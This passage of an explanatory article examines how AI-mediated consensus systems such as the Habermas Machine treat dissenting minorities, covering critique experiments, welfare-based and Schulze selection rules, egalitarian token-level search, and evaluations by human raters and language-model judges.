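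The critique-exclusion experiment already produced the material for a better test. Its participants ranked second-round statements written with and without critiques, and researchers could compute the minority weight of both kinds. If the weight rose only in those written with critiques, then the critiques, rather than a second round of writing alone, caused the shift.

To find out whose critiques changed the statement, researchers would have to withhold only the minority's critiques, then separately withhold the same number of the majority's, and compare the effects. They would need several runs of each version, because the model's output is partly random and two statements from identical inputs will differ. With only one run of each, a critique that had no effect could look influential. Readers who didn't know which version was which could then check whether the recommendation, its conditions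 or its reasons had changed. Researchers could test the influence of the original opinions in the same way.

It would also help to know at which stage a dissenter's words take effect, since the writing model uses them to draft the candidates and the reward model uses them again to predict that person's vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that removing parts of the system in turn showed that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. They also propose applying the embedding analysis to the whole set of candidates. If the candidates gave the minority fair weight on average but the winners gave it less, the predicted votes or the voting rule would be at fault. If the candidates already neglected the minority, changing the voting rule would help little.

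No independent team appears to have repeated the critique-exclusion experiment or recomputed minority weight. Researchers who reuse the public data have mostly studied other questions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), for example, uses data from the study's citizens' assembly to compare algorithms that pick a few representative opinions from many. These algorithms output what participants wrote, so the question of dissenters' influence on the text hardly arises.

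### What outside readers saw

Tessler and colleagues tested the statements more directly by having people read them, in the experiment that compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The 155 outside raters judged these statements on nine qualities, with five raters for each statement.

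The raters judged the machine's statements better at capturing the majority's perspective (b = 0.225, p = 0.037). They also found them clearer, more informative, less illogical, and less likely to express the writer's personal opinion. There was no statistically significant difference in how well the statements captured the minority's perspective, whether they summarised the opinions fairly, or whether they were polarising.

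The advantage on the majority's perspective may be a false positive. Even if the raters had seen no real differences, nine independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time. The result on clarity (p = 0.001) is much stronger. There was no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority view, but a sample of this size could have missed a modest gap in either direction.

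The human mediators also set a rather low standard for the treatment of minorities. The researchers had trained them, but they were not professionals, and they earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. In a group split four to one, the easiest way to win that bonus is to please the majority. Matching these mediators therefore does not show that the machine would match one whose job was to give each side a fair hearing.

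This experiment had no critique round, so the raters judged only first statements. Their finding is consistent with the minority weight of 0.29, which also suggests that first statements give the minority no special prominence, but it is not evidence about the rise to 0.36. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary for health communicators, correctly reports that the raters found no significant difference on the minority position. However, that finding does not apply to the procedure the summary then recommends, which includes critiques and revision. Asking raters to compare first and revised statements from the same groups would show whether readers can see the extra influence that the embeddings suggest.

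### When a machine passes on the objection

Even when a machine passes on a dissenter's view, the majority may not take it seriously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 96 Korean participants discussed business decisions by chat in groups of four. In each group, three senior members formed the majority and one junior member was the minority. In one condition, an AI system paraphrased the junior member's private messages and posted them among its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which points came from the junior member.

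The disguise was meant to protect the juniors, but the seniors discounted the messages because a machine had written them. The juniors felt ignored even though the system had relayed their views. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which covers the same two designs, also reports that juniors wrote more when the system relayed their views, yet felt less influential, less safe and less satisfied. They fared better when the system only posted its own counterarguments, which made disagreement seem normal without speaking for them.

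A consensus statement is different because the Habermas Machine rewrites everyone's opinion, so the majority cannot dismiss only the dissenter's part as machine-written. Its groups also had no seniors and juniors. The juniors' loss of ownership is more likely to carry over to consensus statements. If Martin's critique changes "every shop" to "most shops", he may not notice, or may assume that someone else asked for the change. The published procedure has no step for telling participants which critique led to which change, so a dissenter can influence the text without knowing it.

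## What selection rules imply for a minority

After the writing model drafts 16 candidates, a selection rule picks the one that goes forward, and the choice of rule can determine whether wording that suits a dissenter has any chance. The 2022 system applied a formula to predicted scores, while the Habermas Machine holds an election. An election is harder to sway by exaggeration, but in some cases it leaves a minority worse off than the formula would.

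### Averages, products and minimums

Bakker and colleagues took their rules from welfare economics, where a social welfare function turns the well-being of many people into a single figure. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted scores of a group's *n* members for one statement, the group's welfare is

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α (alpha) measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. As α rises, low scores pull the result down more. When α is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, replaces it. This is the Nash rule. As α approaches infinity, *W* approaches the lowest score in the group, which gives the maximin rule.

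Bakker and colleagues cite a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin for the claim that every welfare function with six desirable properties belongs to this family. Choosing among such rules then means choosing α. Because the rule only re-ranks finished candidates, an operator can change α without retraining either model.

In an invented example, five people rate two statements on the study's seven-point scale. Four strongly agree with statement A and one disagrees, so its scores are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2. The same four somewhat agree with statement B, which is milder, and the dissenter is neutral, so its scores are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4.

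| α | Rule | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian | 6.0 | 4.8 | A |
| 1 | Nash | 5.45 | 4.78 | A |
| 2 | Between Nash and maximin | 4.67 | 4.76 | B |
| ∞ | Maximin | 2 | 4 | B |

Moving from A to B lowers the four supporters' scores by a total of 8 points and raises the dissenter's by 2, so the average falls. The Nash rule multiplies the scores, so proportional changes matter. Doubling the dissenter's score would offset halving one other person's, but B cuts four scores by two-sevenths each, and the product of all five falls from 4,802 to 2,500. Maximin compares only the lowest score in each, 2 in A and 4 in B, so it selects B.

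The choice switches from A to B when α is about 1.9, so a designer can protect this dissenter without going all the way to maximin. But the switching point rises with the size of the group, reaching about 5.8 with 99 supporters instead of four. Any fixed α therefore protects a lone dissenter less as the group grows, and only maximin gives the same protection in a group of any size.

People have long argued about which of these rules is fair. One way to decide is to ask whether a person would choose A or B without knowing which of the five people they would be. The economist John Harsanyi held that a rational person would treat each position as equally likely and choose the higher average, which is A. The philosopher John Rawls argued for making the worst position as good as possible, which favours B. Bakker and colleagues cite his *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for the maximin rule.

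But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and by the worst off he meant people with the poorest life prospects, measured by things like opportunities and income. The person who most dislikes a statement on sugar taxes may be the richest in the group. Blair and Larson give a reason that fits the task better: a consensus statement should be agreeable to all parties, so it makes sense to judge it by the person it suits least. They reserve the Nash rule for lotteries over several statements.

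### Whom maximin protects

The dissenter in the example above is also the least satisfied member of the group, but often these are different people. Suppose that Priya, one of the four residents who want to close the high street to cars, will accept nothing short of a total ban. She gives a draft that exempts heavy deliveries a 1, while the other three supporters give it a 6. Martin, who runs the hardware shop, gives it a 4. All four supporters give a draft without exemptions a 6, and Martin gives it a 2. The lowest score is 1 for the first draft and 2 for the second, so maximin picks the total ban. The rule is meant for dissenters, but here it favours a hardliner in the majority over Martin, the only person who opposes the policy.

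Maximin also ignores how many people are unhappy. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 tie with scores of 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, although the second statement has twice as many opponents. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. But both rules rank a statement that everyone scores 3, meaning "somewhat disagree", above the one scored 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, with which four people strongly agree, so the group would receive a consensus statement that nobody supports.

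Selection rules can also reward vague statements. Statement B might be a real compromise, such as a closure with an exemption for heavy goods, or it might read, "Our high street matters to everyone, and the council should weigh the options with care." If both texts score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, every rule in the family treats them the same, since the rules use only the scores. Maximin makes the platitude more likely to win, because one person who hates a definite proposal is enough to make it lose.

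This problem gets worse as groups grow. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of hating a given proposal, there is a 77 per cent chance that nobody in a group of five hates it. For a group of 100, the chance is below 1 per cent. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that maximising endorsement in very large groups could produce "short, bland statements", and they don't limit this concern to maximin.

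Finally, maximin rewards people who exaggerate. If one person's score for a statement falls from 5 to 2, the average in a group of five falls by 0.6. Under maximin, if that 5 was the lowest score, the statement's welfare falls by 3. Since the 2022 scores were predicted from written opinions, a participant would have to exaggerate by writing an angrier opinion than they hold. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine also assumes that participants are sincere, and that people who use such a system repeatedly may learn to manipulate it without understanding exactly how it works.

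### Comparing one person's score with another's

All of these rules require a 4 from Martin to mean the same as a 4 from his neighbour, which Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity. Their training method provides particularly weak support for maximin.

Each of the reward model's training pairs came from a single participant, so a pair can show that Martin prefers one text to another, but not that he likes it less than his neighbour does. Training depends only on the gap between a pair's two scores, so adding any constant to all of Martin's scores would not change any prediction about his preferences.

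The selected statement may change when a constant is added to one person's scores. If both of the dissenter's scores in the first example rise by 5 points, A scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7, B scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9, and maximin switches to A. If both scores instead fall by 1.5 points, the Nash rule switches to B, because the products become about 1,200 for A and 1,560 for B. The utilitarian rule chooses A in every case, because the constant changes both averages by the same amount.

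In social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, averaging requires only comparing gains and losses between people, while maximin requires comparing their levels of satisfaction. The reward model's levels may still carry some information, since it might well predict low scores for every statement when given a bitter opinion. But its training did not correct levels that were wrong, so maximin, the rule with the strongest claim to protect dissenters, depends on the least reliable part of the scores.

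A model trained on choices between pairs of texts gives the two texts widely different scores when it can confidently predict which one a person prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of two points means an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring text, however much or little that person cares. Someone whose opinion is unusual or hard to predict would tend to get narrower gaps, and would therefore count for less in the average. This is an inference from the training method, not a measured effect.

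### What changes with ranked voting

For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues replaced these formulas with the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, attributes the choice to the method's independence of clones and robustness to strategic voting.

Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect*, describe how the Schulze method finds a winner. It compares each pair of texts and records the margin by which voters prefer one to the other. These pairwise wins form chains, as when X beats Y and Y beats Z, and a chain's strength is its narrowest margin. X ranks above Z if the strongest chain from X to Z is stronger than the strongest chain from Z to X. When all the margins differ, exactly one text wins, but ties need a further procedure.

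The chains decide the winner only when group preferences run in a circle, so that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A text that beats every other text head to head wins outright. Schulze (2017), in *A New Monotonic, Clone-Independent, Reversal Symmetric, and Condorcet-Consistent Single-Winner Election Method*, lists this property, the Condorcet criterion, among those his method satisfies.

A text that more than half of the group ranks first therefore always wins, because it beats every other text head to head. In a group of five, three people with the same first choice decide the result, however the other two rank the texts. The same holds for the predicted ballots in the simulated election.

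Ranked voting therefore chooses statement A in the first example, as the utilitarian rule does. The two rules can also choose different statements, and the utilitarian choice may then be better for the minority. Suppose five people score statement C at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and statement D at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Choosing D instead of C lowers the score of each of C's four supporters by one step and moves the dissenter from "strongly disagree" to "agree". D has the higher average (5.2 against 5.0), product and minimum. C still wins under ranked voting, because the ballots record only that four people prefer C and one prefers D.

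A minority can gain influence over a statement when the majority agrees on the policy but not on the text. Suppose two of the four supporters of the closure prefer a total ban and the other two prefer an exemption for deliveries. Martin would rather have no closure, but he ranks the exemption second. His ballot breaks the tie, and the exemption beats the total ban by three votes to two. If a third supporter had preferred the total ban, it would have won by the same margin, and Martin's ballot would not have changed the result.

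The Schulze method is independent of clones, which means that near-copies of a candidate neither split its vote nor gain an advantage from their number. This property is neutral in itself, but when one model writes most of its drafts for the majority, the protection against vote-splitting mainly helps the majority. Suppose three of five people hold the majority view, and 15 of the 16 candidates are near-copies of it, while the last states the minority's view. If everyone voted for a single favourite, the three majority voters might each choose a different copy, and the minority's text would win with two votes. The Schulze method prevents the majority from losing in this way.

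A ranked ballot limits exaggeration, since the most a participant can do against a text is rank it last, but participants may still have reasons to vote insincerely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule that picks one winner, where at least three options can win, will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting a preference, unless one person decides every outcome. For example, a member of the majority might rank a compromise last because it is the main rival to her favourite.

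### Equal votes and equal protection

Tessler and colleagues call the machine fair because each participant's vote has equal weight. The Schulze method guarantees this. If two people swapped ballots, the result would stay the same, so a confident or senior participant has no more power in the count than a hesitant one. Confident or senior people often have more power in ordinary meetings, so dissenters can benefit from equal weighting.

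Counting everyone's vote equally does not limit how badly the result may suit any one person. Schulze writes that a good election method minimises the number of "overruled" voters, which is a sensible aim when a club elects a treasurer. When applied to a consensus statement, this aim favours overruling a lone dissenter, because overruling the other side would add more people to the total.

Suppose five residents vote on ten questions, and each time the same three share a favourite text that the other two oppose. The two lose all ten times, even though all five residents have equal votes. If each side had influence in proportion to its numbers, the two might have expected to win on four of the questions.

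An operator could give the minority more votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention adjusting the aggregation step to amplify minority voices. With a single dissenter, though, a moderate adjustment does little against a united majority. Martin would need four ballots to tie with his four neighbours, and with five he would outvote them. The street either closes to cars or it does not, so no weight would give him a fair share of that one conclusion. He can have a fair share only if the text has several parts, such as a recommendation, its conditions and its exemptions, and some of them go his way.

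Equal voting also does not account for unequal stakes, the subject of the letter by Spang and Coeckelbergh. Returning to the 2022 scores would not solve this, because they predict how much someone will agree with a text, and a person with little to lose can disagree as strongly as someone with a lot to lose.

A rule that favours the majority can still produce statements that include the minority. The machine's first statements gave minority views proportional weight under the Schulze method. Many people in a majority may prefer a statement that acknowledges the minority's problem, and the rule lets them choose it. But the minority's place in the statement then depends on the majority's goodwill or internal divisions, and a less generous majority could choose a different statement.

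### What no rule can choose

No selection rule can add what all 16 candidates leave out. If they all recommend closing the street without exemptions, even maximin can only pick the version Martin dislikes least, perhaps one that scores 3 with him instead of 2.

The chance that no candidate states the minority's view depends on the writing model. If each candidate independently has a 5 per cent chance of stating it, the chance that none of the 16 does is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent. Doubling the pool to 32 reduces this to about 19 per cent. If the model readily writes drafts that state the minority's view for some groups but almost never does for others, the overall risk is higher than these figures suggest, and extra candidates help least in the groups where such drafts are rarest.

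The candidate statements can also include ideas that no participant suggested. In a session on compulsory voting reproduced in the LessWrong explainer, the first winning statement leaned against compulsion and added one such idea, that the government should raise turnout by other means. Such an idea could give a minority a way to agree. After the critiques, however, the new candidates differed from that first winner only in minor details, even though they came from different versions of the system, and one participant still disagreed with the majority at the end. The candidates were so similar that a different voting rule could hardly have led to a different conclusion.

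Blair and Larson regard this as a problem of agenda control, the power to decide which options reach a vote. Letting people write freely takes that power away from whoever would have drafted a fixed list. If a language model then writes the candidate statements, some of that power passes to the model. Its choices about which parts of an opinion to emphasize are hard to inspect, and a fair vote at the end does not correct a bias in the drafting.

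A search for words that suit the least satisfied participant applies the fairness rule while the statement is being written, so it can choose from far more texts than a rule applied to 16 finished drafts. But the search considers only the words that a base language model proposes, usually a small set of the most likely ones. A phrase that the model gives a low probability may therefore never be considered, even if a dissenter would have welcomed it.

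Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that the candidates should on average reflect the balance of opinion in the group, while individual drafts lean towards different sides. The simplest way to add variety would be to write some drafts from the minority's opinions alone. Such a draft might score 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, which loses to statement A on average score and in a ranked vote, and only ties with it under maximin. Drafts that grant the minority one or two conditions have a better chance under every rule. When the candidates are much alike, the choice of rule has little effect, which may be one reason Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference when they tested the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules on people.

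## Tests of egalitarian selection

Maximin ranks statements only by their lowest score, so it should suit the least satisfied member of a group better than ranking by the utilitarian average. Bakker and colleagues tested this with participants and found no such benefit. Later work has applied the egalitarian aim when generating statements, but has used language models instead of participants to judge the results.

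### The 2022 test

The researchers used their main system to produce statements under the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules, and participants rated how far they agreed with each statement. The researchers then calculated the average, product and minimum of each statement's ratings. If the rules worked as intended, the statements produced under each rule would score highest on that rule's measure, so the maximin statements would have the highest minimum.

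None of them did. Three pairs of rules and three measures give nine comparisons, and in eight of them the confidence interval included an even split. In the ninth, the utilitarian statements beat the maximin statements on the lowest rating, which is the measure maximin should improve. One surprising result in nine could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that maximin hurts the least satisfied person, and it doesn't show that maximin helps them.

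The experiment was probably small. The paper gives no sample size for it, but training and the other experiments included 2,920 of the 3,211 participants, leaving at most 291 people, or roughly 60 to 70 groups. The researchers also excluded ties from the win rates. Ties in a group's lowest rating were probably common, because that rating can take only seven values. The test could therefore have missed a modest benefit.

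### Why the rules may have made no difference

Bakker and colleagues suggest that utilitarian selection achieves much of what maximin is meant to achieve. In their main evaluation, the utilitarian statements had higher minimum ratings than statements from any of the three baseline systems. One baseline was the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, so choosing by the average seems to have raised the lowest rating too. They call this a "prioritarian" boost, after the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

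An average can have this effect when the majority is easy to please. Suppose the four supporters of closing the high street would give any sensible draft a 6, while Martin, the hardware dealer, would give a 2 to a draft without exemptions and a 4 to one that exempts heavy deliveries. The exemption raises the average from 5.2 to 5.6, and it also raises the product and the minimum, so all three rules select the draft that includes it.

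However, using a selection rule at all had a fairly small effect. Statements chosen by predicted average beat single unselected drafts from the same model in roughly 60 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. If choosing the best of 16 drafts is only slightly better than taking one at random, switching between rules is unlikely to make a large difference. Either the 16 drafts were too alike for any rule to matter much, or the reward model didn't accurately predict which ones people would like.

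The reward model was better than crude methods such as always choosing the longest statement, but its errors would affect maximin more than the utilitarian rule. Errors partly cancel out in an average, so with five independent predictions, the average's typical error is less than half that of a single prediction. When one person's predicted score is well below the others, maximin relies on that prediction alone. If people's ratings also tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because everyone prefers a well-written draft, the average prediction may indicate even the lowest actual rating better than the lowest prediction does. This could explain why the utilitarian statements unexpectedly won.

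The reward model's training also gave it little basis for judging who was least satisfied, a judgment that maximin requires. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences. Such corrections would be especially useful under maximin, where one bad prediction can decide the outcome.

Finally, many groups had little disagreement to resolve. Only about half of the rounds in the main evaluation were divided, and 37.1 per cent of the rounds on unfamiliar topics. In a united group, the person with the lowest score is usually a lukewarm supporter, so raising that score does not help a dissenter. The published comparison does not separate divided groups from united ones.

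The stored predictions could help distinguish these explanations. If the three rules usually picked the same draft or near-copies, the candidates were too similar or the rules' aims coincided. If maximin picked clearly different drafts with much higher predicted minimums, but the actual minimums were no higher, the reward model's predictions were inaccurate. Bakker and colleagues conclude only that their results do not show different rules leading to different behaviour.

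### A group that disagreed about smoking

Maximin can also side with the majority when there are real alternatives and the ratings are known. Bakker and colleagues print the opinions and ratings of four people who considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Participants 1, 2 and 4 opposed a ban. Participant 3 wanted smoking banned everywhere, including in people's houses, because smoking puts pressure on health services.

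The table shows their ratings of three statements. The first came from the main system, the second from the same fine-tuned model without selection, and the third from Chinchilla with examples in its prompt.

| Statement's position | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 (dissenter) | Participant 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in public places, but not at home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
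| Ban at home if children are present | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ban at home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The first statement, which sides with the majority, has the highest average, minimum and product (735, against 192 and 108). In head-to-head votes it beats the partial ban by four votes to none and the full ban by three to one. Every rule discussed so far would select it, even though participant 3 clearly preferred the full ban.

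The full ban loses under maximin because participant 1 rated it 2, lower than the 3 that participant 3 gave the majority's text. A statement that satisfies the dissenter may leave someone in the majority unhappier than the dissenter was with the majority's text.

Participant 3 liked the statement proposing a partial ban, which seems the natural compromise, less than the one that rejected any ban at home. This is possibly because that second statement supports a ban in public places, which the partial-ban statement does not mention. Participant 3 had asked for a ban in both settings and may have thought that public places mattered more. None of the three statements combines the public ban with the protection for children, though participant 3 might have preferred a draft that did.

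Some majority members' ratings are also hard to predict from their written opinions. Participant 2 wrote that the government has no place banning smoking in someone's home, but agreed with the partial ban. Participant 4 thought smoking should be banned around children, but was neutral about the same text. A reward model that sees only the written opinions could easily have predicted the reverse.

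### Applying the rule while the model writes

Blair and Larson apply the egalitarian aim earlier, as the model chooses each token. They represent each participant with Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with only the question and that person's opinion. At each point in a text, the prompted model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they treat a high probability as a sign that the token suits the person.

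If *p*ᵢ(*a*ₜ) is the probability that person *i*'s model gives to token *a*ₜ after the text so far, the person's score for a statement of *L* tokens is, apart from a scaling constant,

*U*ᵢ = log *p*ᵢ(*a*₁) + log *p*ᵢ(*a*₂) + … + log *p*ᵢ(*a*_L).

The statement's egalitarian welfare is the lowest *U*ᵢ in the group. This is the maximin rule, applied to probabilities instead of predicted ratings.

In an invented example, the text so far is "We would close the street" and the next word could be "permanently" or "except". A supporter's model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while Martin's gives them 0.05 and 0.5. If the two people's scores are equal so far, the search ranks "except" higher, because the lower of its two probabilities is 0.2, compared with 0.05 for "permanently". The scores add up over the text, so if Martin's total is already lower, the next words will depend more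 on his model.

The researchers tried two ways of searching for a statement. Finite lookahead considers every short continuation it can build from the base model's most likely tokens, which gives 16 continuations with two options per step and a depth of four. It finds the one with the highest egalitarian welfare, keeps only its first token, and repeats the process. Beam search keeps several partial statements, four in the main experiment, extends each one, and keeps the best four. In both cases, Llama then cleans up the ending if it is repetitive or unfinished.

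The measure of success was perplexity, which for person *i* is

exp(−*U*ᵢ / *L*),

with the scaling constant left out. A perplexity of 4 means that the person's model gave the tokens an average probability of one in four, using the geometric mean. Blair and Larson report the highest perplexity in each group, so a lower figure means a better result for the person the statement suits least.

The researchers ran each new method three times on their three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset. The simplest alternative, best of four, generates four complete statements and keeps the one whose worst-case perplexity is lowest.

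| Method | Golden age of democracy | UK's ties to Europe | Animals for food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best of four | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

Beam search scored highest on every question. On average, the least favourable personal model gave the tokens in its statements a probability of about 35 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the original Habermas Machine. Finite lookahead came second on two of the questions but did worse than best-of-four on the question about animals.

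### What the perplexity scores measure

The comparison favoured the two search methods because they choose words using nearly the same measure that later scores them. Llama also generated the new statements, represented the participants and supplied the scores. Chinchilla generated the original Habermas Machine's statements, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that this may explain those statements' high perplexity. Llama can assign a low probability to a text simply because another model generated it.

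Results on the question about Europe suggest that much of the improvement has little to do with dissenters. The group had no minority on that question, yet beam search reduced worst-case perplexity from 10.39 with the prompted Habermas Machine to 2.66, a larger proportional improvement than on either of the other questions. The search seems to find phrases to which Llama assigns high probability whichever opinion is in its prompt.

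Low perplexity also doesn't mean everyone agrees with the conclusion. The printed beam-search statement on democracy begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Three of the five participants had taken a more hopeful view, but beam search still had the lowest worst-case perplexity on this question.

This can happen partly because perplexity averages over every token in a statement. Suppose an optimist's model gives the word "not" a probability of only 1 per cent in a statement of 45 tokens. Compared with a word the model was certain of, "not" raises the statement's perplexity by about 11 per cent. The other 44 tokens can easily make up for that, especially when they repeat the question or use familiar phrases about upholding democracy. "Not" counts as only one unlikely word among many, although for the optimist it reverses the meaning of the statement.

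The beam-search statement on animals allows their use for food "as long as they are treated with respect and care". The prompted Habermas Machine's statement included the kind of ban that the critic of farming wanted, but the method's average perplexity on this question was worse, at 8.03 against 2.74 for beam search. A dissenter who wants a specific ban might well prefer the Habermas Machine's statement despite the method's worse score.

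Blair and Larson checked their measure against human ratings, though not ratings of the statements they generated. They used data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. The more of a person's opinion Llama received, the better its probabilities matched that person's ratings. Blair and Larson call the correlation "somewhat low" even with the full opinion.

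In a more encouraging check, the researchers gave the model a short user profile and changed a word in a test sentence to see where its probabilities shifted. With a profile that said "morning", the largest shift came where "pancakes" replaced "spaghetti". With a profile favouring stricter gun control, it came where "more strict" replaced "less strict". The personal models can therefore respond to the words that matter to a person, but one such word may have little effect on the score of a long statement.

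The experiment also lacks a utilitarian comparison, in which beam search would maximize the average score instead of the minimum and everything else would stay the same. Without it, the results do not show whether the egalitarian aim improved the statements or whether any thorough search for probable words would have done so.

### A language model as judge

In an appendix, Blair and Larson report results from a judge that reads whole statements. They used another small model, Gemma 2 9B, to write statements on five questions, with three runs of each method. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then ranked six statements on behalf of each participant. The researchers recorded the worst rank each statement received, so a 6 means it was ranked last for at least one participant.

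They also measured perplexity with two models, Gemma and Llama. Gemma had written the statements, so Llama's scores are more independent. Lower figures are better throughout.

| Method | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 3.33 | 7.43 | 7.58 |
| Best of 10 | 4.33 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| Beam search | 5.07 | 7.84 | 10.16 |
| Best of 5 | 5.33 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
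| Prompted Habermas Machine | 5.40 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| Finite lookahead | 5.80 | 8.01 | 8.49 |

Beam search loses its lead here. It ranks second when perplexity is measured with Gemma but fifth with Llama, which suggests that part of its advantage came from fitting one particular model. Finite lookahead has the worst average rank, 5.80. Because it never ranked better than 5, that average means that in 12 of the 15 runs at least one participant's ranking put it last.

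If GPT-4.1 had ranked the six statements at random, a statement's worst rank would have averaged about 5.0 in a group of three and 5.2 in a group of four. Beam search, best of five and the Habermas Machine are all close to these averages, and only best of 10 and best of 50 are clearly better.

Writing many complete statements and choosing among them therefore worked better than steering each token. The 2022 system used the same basic design, but with 16 candidates and a trained reward model. The improvement from five to 50 candidates fits the idea that the old pool was too small or too uniform for the selection rule to matter. Again, though, there was no utilitarian choice from the same 50 statements to compare against, so the larger pool alone may explain the benefit.

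Searching more widely did not reliably help either. Beam search keeping eight partial statements did worse than beam search keeping four, both on perplexity and in GPT-4.1's rankings. Blair and Larson think the search discarded promising statements too early because it judged them on their opening words.

They also tried a larger group, using opinions from 41 people about how to improve Bowling Green and Warren County. Worst-case perplexity was 3.29 for beam search, 6.17 for best of four and 14.08 for the prompted Habermas Machine. These results come from a single run, with Llama again writing and scoring the texts. The beam-search statement calls for affordable housing, better transport, mental health services and a community that welcomes everyone. The Habermas Machine's statement, which scored worst, is more specific. It includes protection of tenants' rights and support for refugees and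 immigrants, so a small group with one of those concerns would find it named there.

### Newer evidence on the choice of rule

No later study appears to have repeated the 2022 test by asking participants to rate consensus statements chosen under the three rules. The closest evidence from human participants is about other kinds of group decisions. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), online participants chose the best compromise from three options. When the same option had the highest utilitarian sum and the highest Nash product, people usually chose it. The study also compares the Nash product with a version of the Rawlsian minimum. It tested which compromises people think are best, not whether dissenters accept a text that a rule has chosen.

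*Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) tested recommendations for groups. A language model assessed the likely fairness, satisfaction and consensus of several options and used these assessments to pick an aggregation rule for each group. In groups with a minority, users were more satisfied with the results than with those of a fixed majority rule (t = 4.11, p < 0.001). So the choice of rule can make a noticeable difference, at least when the options are separate recommendations rather than similar drafts of one text. However, in six of 16 cases the model chose the additive rule, which is utilitarian rather than egalitarian.

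The newer comparisons for consensus statements use artificial participants. Low and colleagues applied two counting methods to the same rankings on the platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Language-model judges then compared each method's statements with a baseline text on behalf of every agent. Under one judge, statements chosen by the Schulze method won 62 per cent of the clear decisions, and those chosen by a Bradley–Terry count won 57 per cent. Under the other judge, the figures were 93 and 88 per cent. The counting method made little difference, as in 2022, but the researchers did not test maximin.

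Changing the candidate drafts made more difference. When Low and colleagues prompted a model to write drafts around distinctive minority positions, the winning statements beat the baseline only 14 or 23 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Drafts based on different policy directions won 24 or 36 per cent of the time. The measure pools all the agents' decisions, so a statement that pleased two out of ten and disappointed the rest would score badly. The low scores therefore do not show that the minority-focused drafts failed the minority. To assess an egalitarian rule, the researchers would need to report the dissenters' decisions separately.

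Chooi and colleagues found larger differences between rules in simulations. They had ChatGPT write varied statements and generate the preferences of different personas, then checked whether each rule's choice respected a proportional right of veto. Under this standard, a group of 30 per cent of the population can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. The Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes chose statements that violated this standard by a wide margin. The result suggests that the rule can matter when the statements are varied and the preferences are known, though simulated preferences may be tidier than real ones.

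A new human test would therefore need varied candidate statements and groups in which the rules choose different ones. Groups whose members agree, and rounds in which every rule picks the same statement, would make the study more expensive without showing which rule is better for a dissenter. The researchers could show each group the utilitarian and maximin choices in random order, then compare the dissenter's ratings of the two statements and the lowest rating each receives from the group. If the difference between a dissenter's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 70 such groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of half a point.

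## Whether minority members accept the statement or move towards the majority

A dissenter can agree with a group statement and still hold the same opinion on the question. The 2022 study measured only agreement with the text. In the 2024 study, participants also gave their positions again afterwards, and groups had moved closer together. Both studies mostly report results for whole groups, so readers often have to infer how much the minority contributed to them.

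### Agreement with the text

The most useful figure from 2022 is how often everyone in a divided group accepted the same statement, since this requires every dissenter to accept it. Bakker and colleagues counted a statement as unanimous if all participants at least "somewhat agreed" with it. Their main system produced such a statement in 40.8 per cent of divided rounds (confidence interval 35.4 to 46.2), compared with 31.9 per cent for the same fine-tuned model without the selection step, 31.6 per cent for Chinchilla with examples in its prompt, and 33.8 per cent for Chinchilla without examples.

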